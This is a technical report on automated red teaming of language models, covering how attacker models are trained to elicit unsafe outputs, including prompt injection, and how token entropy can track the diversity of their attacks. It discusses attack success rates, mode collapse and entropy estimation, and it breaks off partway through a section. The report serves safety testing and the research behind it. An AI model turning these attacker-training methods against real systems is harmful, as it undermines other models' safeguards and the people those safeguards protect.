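# Token entropy as a measure of attack diversity in automated red teaming

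## Automated red teaming and why the variety of attacks matters

In automated red teaming, one language model writes prompts to test another for unsafe behaviour. *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, a survey by Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), describes red teaming in general as a controlled process in which testers, usually working for the developer, simulate malicious use of a system to find its weaknesses and decide how to fix them. People can do this by hand, but their time is expensive and the number of possible prompts is vast. The model that writes the prompts is called the attacker, and the model being tested is the target (many papers call it the victim or the defender). A judge, usually another model, decides whether each of the target's answers is unsafe.

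Developers use the results both to measure a model's safety and to improve it. In the largest published case, OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report training an attacker with roughly as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, in which untrusted text such as a web page carries instructions that hijack the target. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the attacker's prompts and used the attacker again to test the result. The reason for training on an attacker's prompts is to get more variety than fixed collections of attacks provide. Those collections are small, and a model trained on them can overfit to their patterns and remain vulnerable to other attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore want an attacker to produce different types of attack even when the goal and the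 setting stay the same.

### One query through the loop

A query is one attack prompt sent to the target. The attacker receives an instruction, often with a description of some behaviour that the target ought to refuse, and writes the prompt one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. Two runs from the same instruction can therefore produce different prompts, so the attacker can be treated as a probability distribution over texts. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the attacker's policy.

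The target answers, and the judge scores the answer. In *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025), the judge is a classifier that estimates the probability that the answer is harmful, and a probability above 0.5 counts as a success. The score then guides the next attempt. *Active Attacks* uses it as a reward in reinforcement learning, which updates the attacker's weights to make high-scoring prompts more probable, and the loop starts again.

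What counts as a successful attack in this loop depends on how the target's answers are sampled and judged. The answers are usually random, so the same prompt may succeed once and fail the next time. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) samples five answers to each prompt and averages the scores. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) also samples five, but accepts a prompt only if the judge finds all five unsafe. The choice of judge matters as much as the sampling. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains its attacker on scores from one model and reports results from a different classifier, so the attacker is less able to inflate the reported results by exploiting quirks of the judge it trained on.

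### What the success rate leaves out

The usual summary of a campaign is the attack success rate. Lin and colleagues give the standard formula:

ASR = Σ I(Qᵢ) / |D|

Here D is the set of test queries, Qᵢ is one of them, and I(Qᵢ) equals 1 if the target complies and 0 if it does not. Some researchers count prompts this way. Others count behaviours, and record a success if any of several attempts works. The two methods can give very different rates. If each attempt independently succeeds 5% of the time, then fifty attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reports both kinds of figure for three trained attackers. They succeeded on 73%, 58% and 81% of behaviours with one attempt per behaviour, and all three reached 100% with eight. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison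 requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that are not meaningfully comparable.

Even a carefully defined success rate doesn't account for repetition. An attacker that sends a thousand copies of one working prompt scores 100% but reveals only one weakness. Kwon and colleagues report a case close to this extreme. They drew 1,024 prompts from each of several attackers, grouped the successful ones by meaning, and counted each group as one distinct attack. The attackers included one trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and two trained as GFlowNets, a method that aims to produce each prompt in proportion to its reward. They also included Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that other researchers had trained against a range of targets.

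| Attacker | Success rate | Successful prompts out of 1,024 (approx.) | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 939 | 3 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 960 | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 948 | 134 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 75 |

By success rate alone, the PPO attacker and Stable-GFlowNet perform equally well, and Jailbreak-R1 fails. Yet Jailbreak-R1 found about 25 times as many distinct attacks as PPO did, because almost all of its few successes differed from one another. The counts depend on how similar two prompts must be to fall into one group, so the exact figures are less reliable than the size of the gap. Hu and colleagues account for repetition when they count successes, excluding any successful prompt that shares too many word pairs with an earlier one. They note that a tester could otherwise raise the success rate with a single very effective strategy.

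Repetition also does harm at the training stage, because a target trained on a narrow set of attacks gains only partial protection against others. Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 prompts from each attacker, trained targets to refuse each set, and then tried every attacker's prompts on every trained target. Averaged over four targets, those trained on prompts from a plain reinforcement learning attacker blocked 99.98% of that attacker's prompts. They blocked 63% of the prompts from a GFlowNet attacker, up from 3% before training, and 45% of those from the most varied attacker, which was Yun and colleagues' own, up from 11%. Results against the most varied attacker differed widely between targets, with one blocking 73% of its prompts and another only 24%. Targets trained on the most varied attacker's prompts blocked nearly all of the prompts from the plain reinforcement learning attacker.

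Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect the same effect in a target they trained alongside its attacker. Attacks against it succeeded less than 5% of the time on one standard benchmark, but 24% of the time on a collection of jailbreak prompts unlike those used in its training. They say only that the attacker's narrow range of attacks may explain the difference.

### The 2023 ablation

Researchers knew early on that automated attackers tend to settle on a narrow range of attacks. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* with a much-cited ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see its effect. They trained a small language model, GPT-2-large, to write prompts that would draw harmful output from a larger one. The reward combined a classifier's confidence that the target's output was harmful with a diversity term, which was higher for prompts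 whose numerical vectors lay far from those of others in the same batch.

With both parts in place, the share of toxic outputs in an experiment on toxic text rose from under 1% to an average of 31%. In an experiment on false statements, with a version of GPT-3 as the target, the classifiers labelled 74% of outputs false, compared with 30% without adversarial prompts. When Casper and colleagues removed the diversity term and trained again, 61 of 100 sampled prompts in the false-statement experiment were identical. In the toxic-text experiment, the attacker wrote repetitive strings made almost entirely of two common words, and none of the target's outputs was toxic.

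In the toxic-text case, the attacker settled on an attack that did not work at all. Low variety in an attacker's output is therefore not evidence that it has found a weakness. Even with the diversity term in place, Casper and colleagues still saw some collapse.

These are old models, but the problem persists. *CoFiBreak* (2026) warns that attackers rewarded only for success can still bias a safety evaluation towards near-duplicates. Rewards for variety are also still unreliable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), such a reward slightly lowered success on familiar tasks and raised it on unfamiliar ones, but it made training collapse under some settings, including the best ones found without the reward.

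### Exploration and exploitation

A tester has to decide how to divide a limited number of queries among different kinds of attack. Suppose the tester can make 100 queries and has two kinds of attack to choose from. Kind A is known to work about 60% of the time, and nobody has tried kind B. Using queries on A is called exploitation, and using them on B is called exploration.

If all 100 queries go to attack A, the tester can expect 60 successes and will learn nothing about attack B. If ten of those queries go to B instead, and B works 20% of the time, the expected number of successes drops to 56, but the tester has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing B succeed at least once. The tester would then probably know of two weaknesses instead of one, despite the lower success rate. Ten failures would not show that the target is safe from B, because an attack that works one time in four still fails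 ten times in a row in about 6% of cases.

Exploration can also increase the number of successful attacks. If B works 90% of the time, trying it in ten early queries will almost certainly show that it beats A, and using B for the other 90 queries brings the expected total to 90. If the tester tried B only in the last ten queries, the result would come too late to guide the rest. A tester who wants many successes should therefore explore early and exploit late, so good allocation involves some loss of variety over a campaign. A tester who wants a full list of weaknesses has reason to explore for longer.

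Real campaigns have far more than two kinds of attack, and often nobody has listed them. Token entropy is appealing because anyone with access to the attacker's probabilities can compute it without labels. It measures how uncertain the attacker's choice of the next token is, averaged over the positions in its output. High entropy looks like exploration and low entropy like exploitation. Whether they actually are depends first of all on how past queries influence later ones.

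### How past queries shape later ones

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights, so prompts that scored well become more probable and the change persists. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, point out that most such algorithms concentrate probability on the actions with the highest reward, often until the attacker writes a single prompt. Token entropy therefore tends to fall during training, and it falls in steps because the weights are updated only after each batch. Tava's attacker, for example, writes 1,536 prompts (16 for each of 96 behaviours) before its weights change. Queries within a batch don't affect each other, so entropy plotted query by query would shift between batches and show only sampling noise within them.

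An attacker with fixed weights can still use its history if the earlier attempts, the target's answers and the judge's comments stay in its context, the text it reads before writing. Wallace and colleagues tested this with an attacker they did not train. They compared independent attempts with attempts that the attacker revised after seeing the result of each query. For the same number of queries, revision had the higher success rate, and its advantage grew as the number of queries increased. Revision can lower or raise token entropy. The attacker may closely imitate a successful prompt in its context, which would lower it. Instructions can also raise it, as when Hu and colleagues show their attacker an earlier success and tell it to choose a different topic. Clearing the context removes these effects. The attacker that made independent attempts had a fixed distribution, so its expected token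 entropy stayed the same from the first query to the last, whatever the target did.

Another approach is to have a separate planner choose the type of attack before a language model writes the prompt. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes such planners for a contest with a limited number of interactions, where a probing stage for gathering information came before the stage that counted. The simplest planner took the strategies in turn, while others shifted towards those that had succeeded. The planner in *Red-Bandit* (2025) chooses among versions of the attacker, each specialised in one style, and the record of its choices also shows where the target is weak. In these systems, most of the exploring happens outside the model that writes the prompts. A planner can settle on one type of attack without changing the writer's token entropy, and a switch between specialised writers can make the entropy jump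 although neither writer has changed. Testers therefore need to track how often the planner chooses each type of attack to see whether the variety is narrowing.

Many systems combine these routes. OpenAI's attacker, for example, both learns through its weights and revises within its context. If a tester plots token entropy against the number of queries and sees it fall and then level off, there may therefore be several explanations. The attacker may have found what works and still occasionally try something new, it may be rewording a handful of templates, or it may have stopped learning. It matters whether the tester can distinguish these cases from the curve alone and, if not, what else they need to measure.

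## What token entropy measures and how it is estimated

To calculate token entropy, a tester starts with the attacker's probabilities at a single position. If p(v) is the probability of token v in the attacker's vocabulary, the entropy at position t is

H_t = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely.

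Real vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens, but the calculation is the same for four. If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the entropy is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.25 × 1.386 + 2 × 0.125 × 2.079, or 1.21 nats. The exponential of the entropy, 3.36, is the effective number of choices, meaning that the attacker's distribution has the same entropy as an even choice among 3.36 tokens.

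| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy (nats) | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.00 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.21 | 3.36 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.18 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Token entropy is the mean of H_t over the positions in the output. A message whose three positions have entropies of 1.39, 0.17 and 0 has a token entropy of 0.52 nats, or 1.68 effective choices per token. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, call the number of effective choices the branching factor. In the Llama models they studied, it was typically two to five times lower after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Many attackers, including Tava's, start from instruction-trained models, so their token entropy can be low before they have learned anything about their targets.

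Reinforcement learning researchers have long used entropy to measure exploration, and recent studies apply it to language models that solve mathematics problems. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, treat a higher H_t as a sign of stronger exploration at that position. They also define a simpler measure, the rollout branching factor, which counts the candidate tokens that make up the top 95% of the probability. In the table above, it would be 4 for the first two rows and 1 for the others. Models trained on worked solutions had a higher branching factor than their starting model, but a model given further reinforcement learning did not.

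Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence in *Reasoning with Exploration*. They found higher entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checks its own work. Entropy was also higher in sentences whose meaning was far from anything the model had written before reinforcement learning. These are correlations within solutions to mathematics problems. Red teamers want to know how much one attack differs from the next, which depends on the distribution over whole messages.

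### From tokens to whole messages

Sequence entropy applies the same formula to complete messages, with the probability of each possible message in place of the probability of each token. Nobody can list every message an attacker might write, but the chain rule makes the calculation manageable:

H(message) = E[H₁ + H₂ + … + H_L]

Here L is the length of the message, and E means the average over the messages the attacker would write.

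Suppose an attacker writes two tokens. The first is X or Y with equal probability. After X, the second token is equally likely to be either of two options, and after Y it is always the same. The first token contributes 0.69 nats of entropy. The second has an entropy of 0.69 nats after X and zero after Y, so it contributes 0.35 on average, for a total of 1.04 nats. Calculating the entropy directly from the three possible messages, which have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, gives the same total.

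*Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the rule also holds when messages vary in length. A tester can therefore estimate sequence entropy by sampling messages, adding up the token entropies in each one, and averaging the totals. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average even with few samples.

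A second method takes fewer resources because it uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the attacker drew. A message's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, and average surprisal is also an unbiased estimate of sequence entropy, but a noisier one. At a single position with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the first method gives 1.21 every time, while the surprisal is 0.69, 1.39 or 2.08 depending on the draw. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) reports very stable estimates from two to four samples with the first method. The noise matters less in long messages, because the two methods give nearly the same average per token. Yang and colleagues switch to surprisal for long messages to save memory.

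Small samples are a bigger problem for a tester who has only the text and estimates entropy by counting how often each message appears. If eight messages are equally likely, the true entropy is 2.08 nats, but an estimate from the counts in 16 samples averages only 1.83. An estimate from 16 samples also cannot exceed ln 16, or 2.77 nats, whether the attacker could have written 20 messages or 20 million. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), which counts the final answers in 16 samples, acknowledges this bias and keeps the sampling settings fixed so that trends remain comparable. The same bias affects entropy calculated from the shares of labelled attack categories.

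*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that estimates of one Llama model's sequence entropy rose steadily as the number of samples grew from 4 to 64, and concludes that sampling underestimates entropy. Average surprisal has the same expected value for any number of samples, so it can't underestimate entropy on average. But a small sample will often miss rare messages with very high surprisal, so an individual estimate can easily be too low.

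### Entropy of the pooled words

Some researchers use "token entropy" for a different quantity. They pool everything a model wrote, count how often each token occurs, and calculate the entropy of those frequencies. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) uses the term this way, to measure how varied the vocabulary is. This report calls that quantity pooled-word entropy.

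Token entropy and pooled-word entropy can differ widely. Suppose an attacker always writes the same text of 64 different tokens. At every position it gives the next token a probability of 1, so its token entropy and sequence entropy are both zero. In the pooled text each token has a share of 1/64, so the pooled-word entropy is ln 64, or 4.16 nats. That is the maximum for a vocabulary of 64 tokens, and it stays the same if the attacker sends a thousand copies.

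Token entropy measures the uncertainty about the next token once the earlier tokens are known, while pooled-word entropy is calculated from overall word frequencies, without context. Given enough text, pooled-word entropy is never lower than the average token entropy, because the pooled frequencies are a mixture of all the next-token distributions, and a mixture's entropy is at least the average entropy of its parts. High pooled-word entropy is therefore weak evidence of whether an attacker is repeating itself. A tester needs to check which of the two measures a published curve shows.

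### Strategy and wording

Token entropy detects exact repetition, but it doesn't distinguish a new kind of attack from a new wording of an old one. For example, two attackers might each choose with equal probability among eight messages of 20 tokens. Attacker A's messages use eight different strategies, while attacker B's are eight wordings of the same strategy. Both attackers have a sequence entropy of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, and a token entropy of 2.08 / 20, or 0.104 nats, which is equivalent to 1.11 effective choices per token.

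The difference appears when sequence entropy is split into two parts. If each message reveals its strategy, then knowing the message means knowing the strategy too, so the entropy of the pair is the same as the entropy of the message alone. Applying the chain rule to the pair, with the strategy first, gives

H(message) = H(strategy) + H(wording given strategy)

The last term is an average over strategies, weighted by how often the attacker uses each one. The sum is 2.08 + 0 for attacker A and 0 + 2.08 for attacker B. If some messages could belong to more than one strategy, the right-hand side is too large by the uncertainty about the strategy that remains after reading the message.

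An attacker could move from one extreme to the other without any change in its entropy:

| Strategies | Wordings of each | Strategy entropy | Wording entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2.08 | 0 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.104 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 2.08 | 0.104 |

If these rows were four checkpoints in a campaign, the entropy curve would stay level while the attacker went from eight strategies to one. The example doesn't show that real attackers behave this way, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that raising an attacker's mean token entropy did not restore its variety of strategies.

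Researchers outside red teaming use the same split. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) groups responses that have the same meaning, adds the probabilities within each group, and calculates the entropy of the group totals, known as semantic entropy. Unlike the entropy of the full text, semantic entropy does not rise when a model merely paraphrases itself.

High entropy on tokens of similar meaning also occurs in practice. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's answer to a puzzle about players swapping positions. At the start of the last sentence, the model gave probabilities of 0.252 to "At", 0.222 to "After" and 0.173 to "Now", all of which led to the same conclusion. Earlier in the answer, it gave 0.773 to "left" and 0.222 to "right", and that choice determined whether the answer was correct. These probabilities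 imply an entropy of at least 1.35 nats at the start of the last sentence but only about 0.6 nats at the choice between "left" and "right".

Shi, Asi and colleagues (2025) also point out in *SwiReasoning* that entropy alone does not guarantee variety of meaning, although the two rose together in their measurements. They compared ordinary text generation with a mode in which the model carries forward a blend of possible tokens instead of choosing one. The blended mode had higher average entropy (0.444 against 0.213), and its five leading candidates were less alike (average similarity of 0.118 against 0.185). Higher entropy may often come with more varied meaning, but a tester has to measure meaning separately to know whether it does.

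### Temperature and missing probabilities

Token entropy depends on sampling settings as well as on the attacker's weights. One such setting, temperature, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes temperature in its definition of token entropy. In the four-token example, the entropy is 1.21 nats at a temperature of 1, but it falls to 0.82 at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 1.34 at a temperature of 2. A tester who changes the temperature halfway through a campaign will therefore see a sudden change in entropy that isn't caused by learning.

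Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Yang and colleagues keep only the most probable tokens that together reach 90% of the probability, rescale their probabilities, and calculate entropy from those. This describes the text the model can produce under those settings, whereas the entropy of the full distribution describes the model before any exclusions. Either measure is reasonable, but switching between them changes the entropy curve.

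Testers who run the attacker model themselves can see the probability of every token. Commercial interfaces usually return only the few most likely tokens, and researchers handle the missing ones in different ways. *HALT* (2026) rescales the top 20 probabilities so that they sum to 1. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) treats all the missing tokens as one, which gives a lower bound on the true entropy. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) leaves them out and calculates the most entropy they could contribute. For n missing tokens with total probability Q, this maximum is Q × ln(n/Q).

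Across the 12 models in *HALT*, the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability. If 100,000 tokens are missing, the maximum error in the entropy estimate is 0.73 nats when the top 20 hold 95%, and 0.05 nats when they hold 99.7%. Real errors will be smaller, because the remaining probability is never spread evenly over the missing tokens. Still, 0.73 nats is more than three times the average entropy that Shi and colleagues measured in ordinary text generation.

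*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.999 between entropy from the top 20 tokens and entropy from the full vocabulary. The truncated estimate therefore rises and falls with the true value, but its level could still be wrong. The error can also change over a campaign. If training concentrates probability on the leading tokens, the estimate omits less probability later on, so it will tend to understate the fall in entropy. One way to check is to compare different cut-offs on a model whose probabilities are fully visible. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026) did this for a related information measure and found differences of less than 0.00002 between the top 20 and the top 256 tokens.

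### Message length and position

Dividing by length makes token entropy sensitive to text that doesn't affect variety. If attackers A and B each add the same fixed 20-token ending to every message, their token entropy halves to 0.052 nats, even though each still has eight messages.

The order of averaging also affects the result. Suppose half of an attacker's messages have 10 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats, and the other half have 40 tokens with an average of 0.1. Averaging within each message and then across messages gives 0.30 nats. Averaging over all tokens gives 0.18, because the long messages contribute more tokens. If the share of long messages then rises to 80%, the per-message average falls from 0.30 to 0.18, and the per-token average falls from 0.18 to 0.12. The average total per message, which estimates sequence entropy, falls only from 4.5 nats to 4.2. Reporting this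 total and the average length alongside token entropy would show how much of a fall came from longer messages.

Entropy also varies widely between tokens in the same message. Wang and colleagues analysed more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% had more than 0.672 nats, which is about the entropy of a choice between two equally likely tokens. A message's mean entropy therefore depends on a minority of high-entropy tokens and on how much routine text surrounds them.

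A fall in token entropy does not prove that an attacker has stopped exploring. Suppose the first token of a 20-token attack selects one of eight equally likely strategies, which gives it 2.08 nats of entropy, and each of the other 19 tokens has 0.1 nats from uncertainty about wording. The average token entropy is 0.199 nats. If training removes the uncertainty about wording, the average falls by almost half, to 0.104 nats, although the attacker still uses all eight strategies equally. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a real case of this kind in a reasoning model, whose average token entropy collapsed because most routine tokens became nearly certain, while its semantic entropy stayed high.

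Some high-entropy positions matter more than others. Deng and colleagues found that entropy was high at both the start and the end of solutions to mathematics problems. Replacing uncertain tokens near the start greatly affected whether the final answer was correct, while replacing those near the end had little effect. Attack prompts may follow a different pattern, but a plot of entropy by position would show where the uncertainty lies.

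The tester also has to decide which text counts as the message. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained some attackers that reason in writing before they produce a prompt. The target never sees this reasoning, but it can be much longer than the prompt, so including it could make the average mostly reflect the reasoning instead of the prompt. The tester should also leave out blank padding after the end of a message, since it adds positions with zero entropy.

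### Comparing two points on a curve

Two entropy values are comparable only if the tester used the same temperature, treated unlikely tokens the same way, counted the same positions and averaged by the same rule. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, must also be the same. A tokenizer that splits words into more pieces spreads the same sequence entropy over more positions, which lowers the average. This rarely matters within one campaign, but it affects comparisons between attackers built on different models.

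The instructions need to match as well, because token entropy measures the attacker's uncertainty after it has read them. An attacker that writes one fixed prompt for each of 100 behaviours has a token entropy of zero, although it produces 100 different prompts. More informative instructions generally leave the attacker fewer choices. Yang and colleagues found that the amount of information in a prompt affected both how high the branching factor started and how quickly it fell. If a campaign moves from vague instructions to detailed ones, or adds earlier attempts to the context, entropy can change even though the attacker's weights stay the same.

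During reinforcement learning, the software may calculate the attacker's entropy on text that an older copy of the attacker wrote. Wang and colleagues use the newer copy's probabilities for this calculation. The result measures the newer copy's uncertainty along the older copy's text, but the chain rule requires text from the model being measured, so the tester needs to sample messages from the newer copy to estimate its sequence entropy.

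Tava used this kind of controlled comparison for a different measure, the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same behaviour. At every checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of the same 26 behaviours, at a temperature of 1.0 and with the same random seeds. Tava also compared attacks within three bands of message length, so that a change in length was less likely to be mistaken for a change in variety. The same design would work for token entropy.

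Even under fixed conditions, the same token entropy can correspond to different amounts of variety at different stages of training. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that higher entropy per token went with greater differences in meaning between a model's outputs. After fine-tuning, the same increase in entropy came with nearly three times as large an increase in those differences. An attacker in training is being fine-tuned, so a tester can't assume that the relationship measured at the first checkpoint still holds at the last.

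## Why entropy falls and what can make it level off

How far an attacker's entropy falls during reinforcement learning depends on the reward and on the rest of the training objective. Many systems subtract a penalty that grows as the attacker moves away from the model it started as. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the attacks y that the attacker writes. Here π is the attacker's current policy and π₀ is its starting policy. Training then maximises

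average reward − β × KL divergence

where β is the weight of the penalty.

### The best policy under a reward and a penalty

Suppose the attacker raises the probability of attack y slightly. Per unit of probability, this adds the reward r(y) to the objective and costs β × (ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) in penalty. At the best policy, the net gain must be the same for every attack, because otherwise the attacker could do better by shifting probability from one attack to another. So r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) is a constant, and solving for π(y) gives

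π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, note that this policy can be nearly deterministic when β is small.

For example, suppose an attacker starts with three equally likely strategies that earn average rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Penalty weight β | Probabilities of the three strategies | Entropy (nats) | Average reward |
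|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.426, 0.316, 0.258 | 1.08 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.766, 0.171, 0.063 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.997, 0.002, under 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

At β = 0.05, the attacker almost never uses the second strategy, even though it works half as often as the first. The formula multiplies the odds of choosing the first strategy over the second by exp(reward difference/β), which here is exp(0.3/0.05), or about 400.

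The same table also applies to training without a penalty. In a simple model of training, each step multiplies the probability of each strategy by exp(ηr), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After n steps, the policy is the same as the best policy for β = 1/(nη). With a step size of 0.1, entropy is 0.68 nats after 50 steps and 0.02 after 200, and it keeps falling towards zero. With a penalty weight of 0.2, entropy would instead level off at 0.68 nats.

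If two strategies tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them earns the same average reward, so an objective based on reward alone does not favor keeping both. Kwon and colleagues instead trained GFlowNet attackers to sample attacks with probabilities proportional to reward. In the example, those probabilities would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and entropy would settle at 0.90 nats.

### The covariance result

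Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, analyse how entropy changes in a single training step. Their result uses the advantage of an action, A(a), which measures how far its reward is above or below average. For a method known as natural policy gradient, the change in entropy is

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(ln π(a), A(a))

Entropy falls when actions that are already likely earn above-average rewards, which makes the covariance positive, and rises when unlikely actions earn the high rewards, which makes the covariance negative. For ordinary policy gradient, π(a)A(a) replaces A(a). Both versions assume small steps and a separate adjustable parameter for every action in every context. Language models share parameters between contexts, so the formula is only approximate for them.

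Suppose an attacker uses three strategies with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and takes one step of size 1.

| Rewards, in the same order | Covariance | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.123 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | −0.107 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

In the second row, the rarest strategy is the best, so training at first spreads the probability more evenly and entropy rises. If the rewards stay the same, entropy reaches about 1.04 nats after five steps, then falls to 0.46 by the tenth as the formerly rare strategy comes to dominate. A rise in entropy early in a campaign may therefore mean that the attacker has just found something better than its usual approach.

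Cui and colleagues checked the result by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The covariance and the loss of entropy followed similar curves, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. Across 11 models, 73% of the total loss of entropy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps, and 94% came in the first 800. *ENVS* (2026) points out that the narrowing also compounds, because each update uses samples from a policy that earlier updates have narrowed.

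A small number of tokens account for much of the effect. At the first training step, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 across all tokens. *UloRL* (2025) tested a related idea by excluding from training the tokens in correct answers to which the model already assigned a high probability. Entropy fell gradually in all three models under ordinary training but rose when training excluded those tokens.

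In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) separated the tokens by advantage instead. Ordinary training gave an entropy of 0.018. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantage gave 0.015, and training only on those with zero or negative advantage gave 0.88. This supports the covariance explanation, since a model mostly samples tokens it already favours, and a positive advantage then makes them even more likely.

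The entropy curve also depends on training settings, not only on rewards and probabilities. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports results that contradict the covariance prediction and relates them to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets unlikely but successful tokens gain more probability, entropy was 0.54 instead of 0.018. Entropy was also lower with more updates per batch: 0.118 with one, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Two red-teaming campaigns that use the same number of queries could therefore have different entropy curves because one reuses each batch more often.

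Jin and colleagues also found that less varied training data usually led to lower entropy. Their experiments used only mathematics problems, but an attacker trained on a few closely related behaviours may also lose entropy faster than one trained on a wide range.

### Scarce rewards

An attacker facing a well-defended target may rarely succeed. The effect on entropy depends partly on how the training method scores attacks. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Bullwinkel and colleagues use, compares each attack with others written for the same behaviour. It calculates the advantage as

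A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 8 of 16 attacks succeed, each successful attack has an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 3.87. A rare success therefore influences the next update much more than a common one does.

Chance also matters more when successes are rare. Suppose two kinds of attack each work 1% of the time, and the attacker tries each one 50 times. There is a 37% chance that neither succeeds and a 16% chance that both do. In the remaining 48% of cases, only one kind succeeds, so training favours it even though the other is equally good. The attacker then samples the other kind less often, which makes the imbalance less likely to be corrected. If both kinds worked 20% of the time, both would almost certainly succeed at least once.

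The narrowing can also spread between tasks. Song and colleagues found that trained models gave less varied answers to mathematics problems they had not yet solved than the starting model did over the same number of samples. A problem the model has never answered correctly produces no learning signal of its own, so they conclude that training on solved problems reduced variety on the unsolved ones. In red teaming, a few early successes could similarly influence how the attacker approaches every other behaviour.

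Entropy can also take longer to fall when successful attacks are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed, 85% of groups of 16 contain no success and therefore provide no signal. Cui and colleagues also found that covariance was lower on harder problems. Entropy may therefore stay high for a long time and then fall quickly once the attacker finds an attack that works.

### A growing context of successes

An attacker with fixed weights can narrow in a similar way if its context fills with earlier successes. In a simple model, three strategies have success rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the attacker picks each one with a probability proportional to one plus the number of that strategy's successes in the context. Strategies that succeed more often appear more often in the context, so the attacker picks them even more often.

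On average, the probabilities follow the same path as in the table for β, but more and more slowly. Entropy falls from 1.10 nats to about 0.68 after 50 queries, 0.27 after 500 and 0.10 after 5,000. A plot of entropy against queries would look almost level late in the campaign, even though the attacker would still be narrowing its range of attacks. Real attackers may follow this model only loosely.

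### Five causes of a level curve

Entropy may level off because a penalty or bonus balances the reward. An entropy bonus is a term in the objective that rewards higher entropy. If the attacker starts with equally likely strategies, a bonus with weight β has the same effect as a KL penalty with that weight, because the two terms differ only by a constant. In the three-strategy example, a bonus with a weight of 0.2 would hold entropy at 0.68 nats.

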